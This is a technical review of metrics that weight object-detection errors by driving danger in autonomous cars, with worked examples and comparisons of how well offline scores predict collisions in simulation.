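Like CUBICS, the usual scores for ranking detectors count every missed person equally, however great the danger. Several groups have proposed weighting each error by the danger it creates, which they estimate from the positions and speeds of the road users, the change in the car's planned path, or the braking and steering needed to avoid a collision.

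### How standard detection scores work

A detector outputs boxes, so a scoring program must decide which of them match real objects. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU). For a detected box D and a true box G:

IoU = area shared by D and G / total area covered by D and G

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. KITTI, the collection of street images, requires at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. Seen from above, a person fills a square with sides of perhaps 0.6 metres. If the detector draws a box of the right size 0.3 metres to one side, the IoU is 0.18 / 0.54, or 0.33, and the program records both a miss and a false alarm. The same shift along the length of a 4.5-metre car leaves an IoU of 0.875.

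Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. The program lowers the threshold one report at a time, notes precision and recall after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫ P(R) dR, from R = 0 to R = 1

Here P(R) is the precision at recall R. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians, and the detector's reports, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. It never finds the fourth pedestrian. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes.

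*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a large set of driving data from Boston and Singapore, with a score designed for driving. It matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, computes AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results. For matched objects it also measures five errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is:

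NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over the five errors]

In the original comparison, the lidar detector PointPillars and the camera detector MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4 per cent. PointPillars had a higher NDS, 45.3 per cent compared with 38.4, mainly because its average velocity error was 0.32 m/s, while that of MonoDIS was 1.55 m/s. Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

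### Two missed pedestrians

Suppose one of the four pedestrians is crossing the car's lane 20 metres ahead, and another is standing on the pavement, 5 metres to the side. Missing the first may kill someone, while missing the second will probably have no effect, but the detector's recall is 0.75 and its AP is 0.69 in both cases. The five extra errors in NDS don't distinguish the two cases either, because they cover only objects that the detector has found.

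Gharib and Bondavalli argue in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems* that recall and precision put too little emphasis on wrong predictions. This is overstated for recall, which drops with every miss, though by the same amount however harmful the miss. They point out that missing a pedestrian may be catastrophic, while the effects of a false alarm range from insignificant to catastrophic. They propose a third answer, "I do not know", for uncertain cases, which lets a system respond cautiously to doubtful detections but still doesn't distinguish a person in the lane from one on the pavement.

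A simple remedy is to weight each object. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives every object a criticality weight κ between 0 and 1. As *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains, κ combines three values, for the object's distance, whether its path crosses the car's, and the time to collision. In its simplest form, safety-weighted recall is then:

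weighted recall = sum of κ over the objects found / sum of κ over all objects

If κ is 0.9 for the person in the lane, 0.1 for the one on the pavement and 0.2 for each of the other two, missing the person on the pavement gives a weighted recall of 1.3 / 1.4, or 0.93. Missing the person in the lane gives 0.5 / 1.4, or 0.36. The weights are not probabilities of harm, so a weighted recall of 0.93 does not mean the car avoids 93 per cent of possible collisions. For a false alarm, the program must compute κ from the position and speed the detector reported, because there is no real object to measure.

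### Relevance, quality and detection time

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, built a fuller score on the same idea. They presented it at a conference in September 2020, and a preprint followed in December 2025. For a detector without tracking, the score is in effect:

S = (MODA + MODP) / 2 × f_c × f_t

The first factor measures quality. MODA is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses and false alarms) to real objects. MODP is the average IoU of the matched boxes, with a penalty for boxes that fit poorly, which is larger for those close to the car.

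To obtain the relevance factor f_c, the program predicts where everyone will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10 per cent. It marks a missed object as critical if the object would come closer to the car than the safe distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical set of driving rules. It then estimates the impact speed and assigns 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for probable death. The lowest value in the frame becomes f_c.

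The time factor f_t is 1 if the detector finds objects within 0.1 seconds after they enter the danger area. It falls to 0 if detection takes as long as braking, and slower-than-average detections count double.

In the scene with four pedestrians, one miss and one false alarm give a MODA of 0.5. If MODP is 0.8 and detection is prompt, quality is 0.65. S stays at 0.65 if the missed person is on the pavement and the rule treats them as irrelevant, but drops to 0 if the missed person is in the lane and the speed is deadly.

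Volk and colleagues illustrate this with a KITTI scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms. Recall was 5/9 and precision was 1, but S was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist the car might hit. The example does not show that the original scene was dangerous, because they had raised the speeds in the recording to create a possible collision.

The score needs the true positions and speeds of all objects and a model of their motion, but no planner. In a simulated motorway scene, it moved RRC, the detector with the lowest recall and mAP of three, from last place to first:

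| Detector | Recall | mAP | Safety score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RRC | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

According to Volk and colleagues, RRC found the fewest objects but the most relevant ones. All three scores are in the lowest of the paper's five bands, "high risk of fatality", so the new ranking doesn't mean RRC is safe.

On a country road, RRC had a recall of 0.14 but a safety score S of 0.79, in the "very good" band. The paper attributes this to the scene having only two objects, one of them too far away to matter. But with a recall of 0.14 and no false alarms, MODA is 0.14, so S should be at most (0.14 + 1) / 2, or 0.57. The published score must depend on some averaging or exclusion that the paper does not describe.

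### Relevance depends on assumed motion

The person on the pavement is irrelevant only if they stay there. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested how well several rules pick out the pedestrians who matter, using simulated accidents:

| Rule | Share of flagged pedestrians who were critical | Share of critical pedestrians flagged |
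|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| RSS distances | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Time to accident | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| New rule for pedestrians | 0.96 | 0.45 |

RSS, the rule used in the score by Volk and colleagues, failed to identify 72 per cent of the critical pedestrians. A detector could miss that entire 72 per cent without lowering f_c.

These figures depend on the definition of "critical", and no standard one exists. The paper describes two ways of labelling pedestrians, and the one that fits these results counts a pedestrian as critical if they could reach the car's path by walking in any direction at their present speed. A time-to-collision rule that assumes everyone keeps going straight is bound to do badly against such labels. The new rule, like the labels, considers where a pedestrian could walk, which gives it an advantage in the test. The results are therefore better evidence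 that the rules disagree than that any one of them is right.

Small details of a rule can make it miss obvious dangers. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replaced the RSS distances with a circle around each pedestrian and treated the pedestrian as critical if the car was inside it. The circle's diameter in metres is eight times the pedestrian's speed in metres per second, which gives a radius of 5 to 6 metres at normal walking speed. As written, the circle has zero size for someone standing still in the lane. The rule also excludes a pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead, whom a car at 50 km/h would reach in about 1.4 seconds. The 2026 rule closes this gap by always counting pedestrians on the road ahead within twice the braking distance.

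Estimating harm requires assumptions too. *EPSM* uses a formula fitted to real accidents for the probability that a pedestrian dies:

P(death) = e^z / (1 + e^z), with z = −8.0941 + 0.0012 V² + 0.0525 A

At a car speed of 50 km/h, the probability is about 5 per cent for someone aged 40 and 29 per cent for someone aged 80. The same miss can therefore receive a different weight depending on the age engineers assume.

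### How far an error changes the planned path

Another way to weight errors is to let a planner show which objects affect the driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next four seconds. For each future moment, the network gives a probability to every 0.3-metre square of ground around the car. It does this once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes. The metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences:

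PKL = the sum over future moments of D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = the sum over squares of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the probability of a square given the true boxes, and Q is its probability given the detected boxes. PKL is 0 when the detected boxes match the true ones exactly. Higher values are worse.

In a simplified example, the planner chooses only between "stop" and "drive on" at a single moment. It might give "stop" a probability of 0.9 when the detector sees the person in the lane, and 0.1 when the detector misses them. Then D = 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Missing the person on the pavement might change the probability of "stop" only from 0.10 to 0.08, which gives a D of about 0.003.

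PKL needs a trained planner, a map and the true boxes. It also assumes that other road users don't react to the car during the four seconds. When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from scenes, PKL rose more for near and fast ones, while NDS stayed about the same. By PKL, the worst moment for MEGVII, then a leading detector, was a false detection directly in front of the car that made a truck appear to move backwards. MEGVII's best moment included false detections of several pedestrians, which did not matter because the car was waiting at a light.

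### The comparison with human judgement

Philion and colleagues then showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, two versions of a two-second scene with different artificial errors and asked which was more dangerous. They collected 730 answers on 75 scenes where NDS and PKL disagreed, and 79 per cent of the answers agreed with PKL.

This is good evidence that PKL matches people's impressions better than NDS when the two metrics conflict. But the errors were artificial, with 5 per cent of objects missing and one false alarm per frame, and NDS had to be adapted because it was not designed for single scenes. Some workers also seem to have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", although no version showed a collision. The study compared the metrics with people's opinions, not with how a car drives in simulation or on a road.

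Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection contest. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45. The choice of metric therefore matters most among the better detectors, from which a carmaker would probably choose.

### When the planner hides an error

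PKL only measures errors that change the planner's output. Suppose a poor planner gives "stop" a probability of 0.10 when it is shown the person in the lane, and 0.08 when it is not. Missing that person scores 0.003, the same as missing the one on the pavement. Philion and colleagues call the planner they trained "good enough" and do not claim it is perfect. It put its highest probability on the right square 19 per cent of the time, and its best guess was 1.27 metres off on average.

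Their planner also receives no information about classes. Its input has three map layers and five showing which areas were occupied at successive moments. In Tempe, Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman, which disrupted its path prediction. If the boxes had stayed the same, those changes would have left this version of PKL at 0. To reveal the problem, the metric would have to use Uber's own planner or one that depends on class in the same way.

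Some of the results of Guo and colleagues show how the driving situation can mask poor detection:

| Detector | mAP, all scenes | mAP, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGVII | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MonoDIS | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.22 |

Both detectors had better PKL scores at night, although they were worse at finding objects. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, so planning is easier. A detector that rarely finds anyone in the dark can therefore score well on empty streets. Guo and colleagues also report the median PKL to limit the influence of outliers. The median makes sense for ranking contest entries, but a safety engineer needs to see the outliers, because a rare miss that completely changes the plan may kill someone.

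PKL also penalizes any change of plan, whether or not it is dangerous. The planner isn't given the car's route, so at a junction an irrelevant error may shift its prediction from left to right and raise the score. Adding more false objects doesn't always raise the score. When Guo and colleagues placed imaginary cars in a circle 3 metres from the vehicle, PKL was 199 with five cars and 179 with thirty, perhaps because five were already enough to make the planner keep the car still.

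### How much braking or steering an error demands

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units and don't need a planner. If an object moves at constant speed, the braking needed to avoid it is:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

Here v is the speed at which the car approaches the object, R is the distance between them, and t is the system's reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. For a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) towards the person in its lane, the required deceleration is 2.7 m/s² at 40 metres and 6.2 m/s² at 20 metres. The maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the highest required deceleration while the detector misses the object. If the detector does not detect the person until the car is 20 metres away, MDR is 6.2 m/s², just inside the paper's most serious range, "imminent".

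False alarms have a separate metric, false speed reduction (FSR), which is the average braking demand multiplied by the time the false object persists. In one nuScenes recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object ahead for 19 seconds. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but FSR reached 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h of unnecessary slowing.

A third metric, lateral evasion acceleration (LEA), estimates the steering needed to go round an object:

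LEA = 2 × Δy / T²

Δy is the sideways distance still needed for clearance, and T is the time left after the reaction time. To pass a person 0.6 metres wide with a margin of half a metre, a car 1.8 metres wide needs 1.7 metres between its centre and the person's. With one second left, this requires a sideways acceleration of 3.4 m/s². Kaul and colleagues use a more cautious collision time, which would give a higher value.

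The two missed pedestrians now compare as follows:

| Missed pedestrian, 20 metres ahead | Braking demand | Steering demand |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | 6.2 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
| On the pavement, 5 metres to the side | 6.2 m/s² | 0 |

The braking formula ignores sideways distance, so Kaul and colleagues first check whether a collision is possible within five seconds if both parties can accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s². After 1.5 seconds, each could have moved 2.25 metres towards the other. Together with half their widths, these movements cover 5.7 metres. A collision with the person on the pavement is therefore possible, and that person receives the full braking score. This example extends the method to pedestrians, whereas the published results cover only cars and trucks.

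Those results have the same problem, since about 90 per cent of the missed cars that MDR rated critical or worse in nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check that follows only one predicted path for each vehicle kept 2 per cent of all misses, but it could exclude someone who turns into the road later. Kaul and colleagues recommend adding a map and describe the metrics as tools for finding cases to inspect, not for certifying safety.

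FSR can also rank errors questionably. One false object that would have required braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that would have required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. The second would cause much harsher braking, which may be more dangerous with a car close behind. The highest FSR in the study was 200 m/s, far above the speed of any car on the road. FSR is therefore better read as a measure of accumulated nuisance than as an actual loss of speed.

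### Combining different errors in one score

Keeping misses and false alarms apart can reveal weaknesses that a combined score would hide. Kaul and colleagues report these totals for cars in nuScenes:

| System | Recall | False objects | Total MDR from misses (m/s²) | Total FSR from false alarms (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 0.70 | 36,239 | 7,550 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 0.67 | 40,172 | 8,247 | 39,955 |
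| BEVFusion | 0.60 | 3,440 | 9,766 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint raised more false alarms than AB3DMOT, but they required less braking in total. BEVFusion was by far the best on false alarms and the worst on misses. Adding the last two columns together would put BEVFusion well ahead and hide its extra misses. Part of the contrast may come from using a confidence threshold of 0.1 for all three systems, whose confidence scores are not comparable.

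NDS permits the same kind of trade. A detector with an mAP of 0.60 and an average of 0.40 on the five box errors has an NDS of 0.60, and so does one with an mAP of 0.50 and an average of 0.30. The second detector may miss more people, but its more accurate boxes around the people it finds offset those misses in the score.

Some scores limit how far good results can offset serious errors. In the formula of Volk and colleagues, a single probable death sets the frame's score to 0. *EPSM* gives the worst error 16 times the normal weight and combines its scores for objects and lanes with a formula that gives more weight to the lower one. An object score of 0.04 and a perfect lane score give about 0.16 before final adjustments, compared with 0.52 for an ordinary average.

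Averaging over time can still hide a dangerous moment. In one simulated scene in *EPSM*, the system failed to detect a car approaching from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while the F1-score, a combination of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Over 159 accident scenes, the lowest object score was 0.02, but the average was 0.70, which the paper labels "good". The labels are also a matter of choice. Volk and colleagues called scores from 0.4 to 0.6 "good", and Gamerdinger and colleagues later called the same range "bad". Engineers who use such a score should therefore report the worst frames with the average and keep the underlying errors available for inspection.

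## Testing whether a metric predicts unsafe behaviour

A metric that weights errors by distance or braking demand may seem a better guide to danger than plain recall, but somebody has to test whether it is. The test has four steps:

1. Collect many detectors of differing quality.
2. Score each one offline, on recorded data, with every metric under comparison.
3. Install each detector in the same real or simulated car, keep everything else unchanged, and let the car drive.
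4. Compare the scores with an outcome that nobody used to design the metrics, such as the number of collisions.

The third step is a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. Kaul and colleagues note that re-planning can compensate for a perception error, for example when the car sees a person one frame late and still brakes in time. But small errors can also build up until the car is somewhere it should not be. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two driving models with the same offline error can drive very differently.

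Researchers usually summarise the comparison with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a detector's offline score, y is its outcome in the car, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all detectors. The coefficient is 1 or −1 if the points lie on a straight line, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The detector studies below give only its absolute value.

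### Sixteen detectors and one planner

Schreier, Renz and colleagues ran this test on 16 lidar detectors in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They trained eight types of detector and kept two versions of each, one from halfway through the 72 hours of training and one from the end. They then used each detector to drive a simulated car along 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The detector's bounding boxes went to a tracker and then to PlanT, a neural network that plans the car's path. The simulator supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights directly. Driving all the routes took three days per detector, while computing the offline metrics took about four minutes.

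Schreier and colleagues recorded two outcomes, the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Offline metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
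| Average precision adjusted for heading errors | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Shift in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-based metrics predicted collisions less well than average precision did, although their design is closer to the driving task. They measure, in metres, how far PlanT's path moves when it receives the detected boxes instead of the true ones, so errors that leave the path unchanged do not count. Average precision, by contrast, counts a distant parked car as much as one directly ahead. The planner-based metrics also had an advantage in this test, because the planner that computed them was the one driving the car.

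Schreier and colleagues found that one form of safety weighting, which weights average precision by the inverse of each object's distance, raised the metric's correlation with collisions to 0.955, the highest they reported. Its correlation with the driving score fell, which they attribute to the weighting favouring defensive cars that complete less of the route.

The driving score and the collision count both depend on how far the car drives as well as how safely. In one common version of the driving score, hitting a pedestrian halves the result, so a car that finishes the route but hits someone scores 50, the same as a car that hits nobody but stops halfway. The collision count instead favours a car that hardly moves, since it will rarely hit anything.

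The differences between the metrics are also uncertain. If the 16 detectors were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation with collisions would run from about 0.75 to 0.97 for NDS and from 0.44 to 0.92 for the average shift in the path. The detectors came in pairs of the same type, so the uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. Schreier and colleagues also computed each detector's offline scores from recordings of that detector's own test drives. A carmaker would normally use a separate data set, and scores from it might predict collisions less well.

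The study did not include PKL, the planner-based metric from Philion and colleagues, which compares probabilities rather than distances. The study's results are a reason to test whether PKL predicts collisions, but they do not show whether it does.

### Why a change of plan is a weak sign of danger

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, offer an explanation that fits these results. Suppose a detector reports a traffic cone that isn't there, and the car makes a wide detour around it without hurting anyone. Now suppose the detector puts a real cone slightly to the left of its true position, and the car swerves slightly to the right and hits it. The second error changes the car's path much less than the first, but the outcome is worse.

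They propose measuring how an error changes the planner's valuation of its options. In their example, a car 2 metres wide can drive on or brake hard. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to hitting a cone and 5 to braking hard. The cone actually occupies the space 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line, so driving on has no penalty and is better than braking by 5. If the detector places the cone 2 metres too far to the right, the cone appears to be in the car's path. Driving on then seems worse than braking by 5, and the car brakes unnecessarily. If the detector instead places the cone 5 metres too far to the right, the cone appears on the other side of the car, out of its path. Driving on is still better by 5, so the larger position error is harmless.

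This method needs a planner with explicit costs, so it doesn't apply to a neural planner such as PlanT. Scores from different planners are not comparable, because each planner has its own costs. Schreier and colleagues wrote that no earlier paper on driving-specific detection metrics, including Li and Yang's, had shown quantitatively that its metric was closer to driving performance than mean average precision (mAP).

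### Does the box cover the object?

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a metric that needs no planner. Uncompromising spatial constraints (USC) measures whether a predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car. It is the product of two numbers:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT is the share of the true box that the predicted box covers in the camera's view. ADR, the average distance ratio, is the geometric mean of three ratios, one each for the object's nearest point, left corner and right corner. Each ratio is the true distance divided by the larger of the true and predicted distances.

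Suppose the rear of a lorry is 20 metres ahead, and a detector gets its size right but its distance wrong by 2 metres:

| Predicted distance | IoGT | ADR | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 m | (20/22)² = 0.83 | 20/22 = 0.91 | 0.75 |

A score based on the distance between centres treats the two errors alike. USC penalises only the second, which could make the car brake too late. The ADR ratio printed in the 2026 paper would give the box at 22 metres a perfect score. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the behaviour in the table.

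A box that is far too large and far too close also has a USC of 1, although the car might brake hard for it. USC says nothing about missed objects or false alarms either. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC over the objects found and over the classes, which gives mAUSC, and combine the result with NDS:

NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

The 2026 paper's correlations between these metrics and collisions come from an earlier experiment. *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 camera detectors in the Prescan simulator. A car drove itself to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path, and the car braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. Each detector had 100 runs, with different pedestrians, walking speeds, crossing times and lighting. The correlations with the collision rate were 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for mAUSC and 0.925 for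 NDS-USC.

Ten of the 12 detectors were retrained versions of a single model, PGD. Five were trained further with a standard objective, and five with an objective that rewards boxes for enclosing the object, which is close to what USC measures. The second group's average mAUSC was 78.5 per cent, compared with 75.7 for the first, while the two groups' NDS differed by only 0.2 points. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between these two ways of training PGD, which would make it weaker evidence that USC can rank unrelated detectors.

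The braking rule also suits the metric, because a box placed too far away delays braking and ADR penalises that error. The outcome was the collision rate, so unnecessary braking did not count against a detector. Even if the 12 detectors had been independent, the intervals would be about 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS.

### Whether the two studies conflict

| | CARLA study | Prescan study |
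|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 16 lidar, of eight types | 12 camera, ten of them versions of one model |
| Task | City routes in dense traffic | Parking while one pedestrian crosses |
| What acts on the boxes | Tracker and neural planner | Full braking for any object in range |
| Average precision and collisions | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| NDS and collisions | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Best metric for collisions | Distance-weighted average precision, 0.955 | NDS-USC, 0.925 |

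The two studies mostly tested different metrics, as Schreier and colleagues did not test USC and Liao and colleagues did not test a planner-based metric. Both found that NDS predicted collisions at least as well as average precision, though the difference in CARLA was only 0.004. The best metric in each study gives extra weight to what is nearest to the car, either the nearest objects or the nearest sides of each object.

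The correlations in the last row cannot be compared, because a correlation tends to be higher when a study includes both very good and very bad detectors than when they are all similar. Eleven of the 12 detectors in Prescan were PGD or versions of it, which may be why mAP did worse there. To find out whether USC beats distance weighting, someone would have to compute both for the same detectors and run those detectors in the same car.

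### Cooperative and end-to-end driving

Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper also applies safety-oriented scoring to cooperative perception, in which sensors beside the road send data to the car. It uses recordings from a junction near Munich and a measure called ego-centric IoU. This is the usual overlap score, except that each part of the true box counts for more the closer it is to the car. The figures below are mean average precision in per cent, with boxes matched by ordinary or by ego-centric overlap:

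| Sensors | Ordinary, car alone | Ordinary, with roadside | Ego-centric, car alone | Ego-centric, with roadside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.6 | 54.1 | 31.0 | 43.3 |
| Lidar | 57.0 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Both | 61.9 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 68.4 |

Roadside sensors helped in every case, but for lidar the gain shrank from 10.5 points to 0.7 under the ego-centric measure. Adding the roadside data tended to shift the predicted boxes slightly away from the car, an error that ordinary overlap does not distinguish from other errors.

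The paper then estimates how many collisions cooperative perception could prevent. It starts from 5.48 collisions a year at a junction with some automated cars and calculates:

reduction = 0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.8 collisions a year

Here, 7.5 is the gain in the ego-centric score when the car uses both sensors, and 5 is the typical spread of such scores. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption guided by the parking experiment. For the spread in collisions, the paper uses √5.48, which is how much the yearly count would vary by chance, but the formula requires the spread caused by differences between detectors.

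As a result, the predicted yearly reduction depends on the length of the period over which collisions are counted. Over four years the same junction would have 21.9 collisions, and the formula would predict 5.6 fewer, or 1.4 a year instead of 2.8. At a junction with one collision a year, it would predict a reduction of 1.2, which is more collisions than the junction has. Liao and colleagues call their assumptions strong and present the figure as an initial estimate, but it is too unreliable to use even as an initial estimate.

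The third experiment used SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that learns detection and planning together. Adding ego-centric overlap to its training objective lowered the collision rate from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, so the version with fewer collisions had the worse NDS.

However, this collision rate is itself an offline metric, since it comes from checking planned paths against recorded nuScenes traffic without a car driving them. *NeuroNCAP* points out that nuScenes contains normal driving without collisions, so it is unclear how such planners would behave when a crash is imminent.

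*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about offline collision rates. It compares published results for eight driving planners on NAVSIM, which scores a four-second path against recorded traffic, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. NAVSIM's overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. With only eight planners, the true value for the collision component could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The planners also differed little on this component, as all eight avoided offline collisions in 97.8 to 99.5 per cent of cases. The planner with the best collision figure came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. The weak correlation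 is therefore partly due to the driving score penalising more than crashes, and it does not show that the collision metric fails to predict them.

*iPad* (2025) compares 20 saved versions of each of two variants of a driving model. Versions with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop simulation, possibly because simulated road users react to the car and recorded ones don't. The SparseDrive result is consistent with safer driving, but confirming that would take a closed-loop test.

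### From a ranking to a limit

Even a correlation of 0.955 does not show whether a particular detector is good enough. If every detector in the CARLA study had caused ten times as many collisions, the correlation would have been the same. Setting a threshold for the score requires the line relating scores to collisions and the uncertainty around it. The typical error in predicting one detector's outcome is √(1 − r²) times the spread of outcomes, where r is the correlation. This is 30 per cent of the spread for r = 0.955 and 64 per cent for r = 0.77. *USC* leaves the choice of a threshold for deployment to future work.

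A metric that predicts unsafe behaviour in one car may not predict it in another. Schreier and colleagues list their reliance on the planner PlanT as a main limitation, because another planner might depend on other features of the detected objects. Their tracker passed an object to the planner only after following it for four consecutive frames, so an object that the detector found in three frames and then missed could fail to reach the planner. A tracker with a less strict rule would pass that object on. Uber's software in Tempe was sensitive to changes in an object's assigned class. A carmaker that replaces its planner or tracker should therefore check whether its preferred metric still predicts unsafe behaviour.

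Dangerous situations are also far more common in simulated tests than on ordinary roads. A pedestrian crossed in front of the car in every Prescan run. Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a historical rate of 1.5 collisions per million vehicles entering a junction with traffic lights, and at that rate 100 runs would almost never produce a collision. Testers therefore have to provoke collisions to get any data, but the errors that cause these may differ from those that cause rare real collisions. A metric could accurately predict how a detector handles ordinary pedestrians who step out suddenly, yet fail to predict whether it recognises someone in a costume.

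### When the metric becomes the training goal

Developers who know which metric decides approval will train for it, and it may then stop predicting unsafe behaviour. In medicine, for example, heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared the drugs with a placebo. Two of the drugs suppressed the beats, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on the placebo.

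Wang and colleagues describe a simple network that matched the best offline results on the nuScenes driving dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration. It did well because cars in ordinary traffic mostly continue their current motion. The metric had separated good planners from bad ones, but it could no longer do so once a model could score well with no information about the road.

USC has a similar problem, since a detector can raise its score by drawing larger boxes that are closer to the vehicle. Liao and colleagues guard against this by keeping a standard accuracy term in the training objective and NDS in the final score. They acknowledge that USC stops distinguishing between boxes once they all cover their objects. In the Prescan study, vehicles using the retrained detectors with better safety scores tended to collide less, so the metric was still linked to collisions after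 one round of training. Engineers would have to repeat the closed-loop comparison for each new generation of detectors and keep at least one outcome measure out of the training objective.

### Closer to real cars

Both correlation studies of detectors took their outcomes from simulation. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) used Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, where a real vehicle responds to a partly simulated scene. The output of Openpilot's perception system correlated with safety measures of the vehicle's response. The paper also shows where purely software-based simulation can mislead.

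Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, studied models that turn sensor data into driving commands. In CARLA, they found an even weaker relation between offline error and driving performance than earlier work had reported. To improve it, they gave more weight to errors on inputs where the model's output was uncertain. They measured this uncertainty by running the model several times on each input with random parts of the model switched off and recording how much its outputs varied. The weighting improved the correlation by over 13 per cent in CARLA and by more on a radio-controlled car, which they tested on an uneven road with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. Because the car was small and slow, this test provides evidence about cameras and physics but not about collisions at 50 km/h.

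Using real collisions as the outcome would require a great deal of driving. At 1.5 collisions per million junction entries, observing ten collisions per detector would take about 6.7 million entries, or more than 100 million for a study of 16 detectors. Less serious events are easier to count. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) ran a braking test on 155 simulated routes and separately counted how often the car failed to brake when it had to and how often it braked hard unnecessarily. The paper states that this describes braking behaviour, not driving safety. A carmaker could collect similar counts from a real fleet, but it would then have to show that cars with fewer such events also have fewer collisions.

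## Deriving the required performance from a system's safety target

A metric that predicts collisions can rank detectors, but engineers also have to decide what score is high enough. One way is to start from the harm that the whole system may cause and work down to the model. The National Academies describe a functional safety assessment in which engineers analyze hazards, assess risks, develop safeguards and then specify safety requirements. For a conventional part, the result may be a failure rate per hour, but the developers of a detector need a limit they can measure on images, such as a minimum recall. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) noted that discussions of how to derive such limits were rarely traceable to the system's safety requirements.

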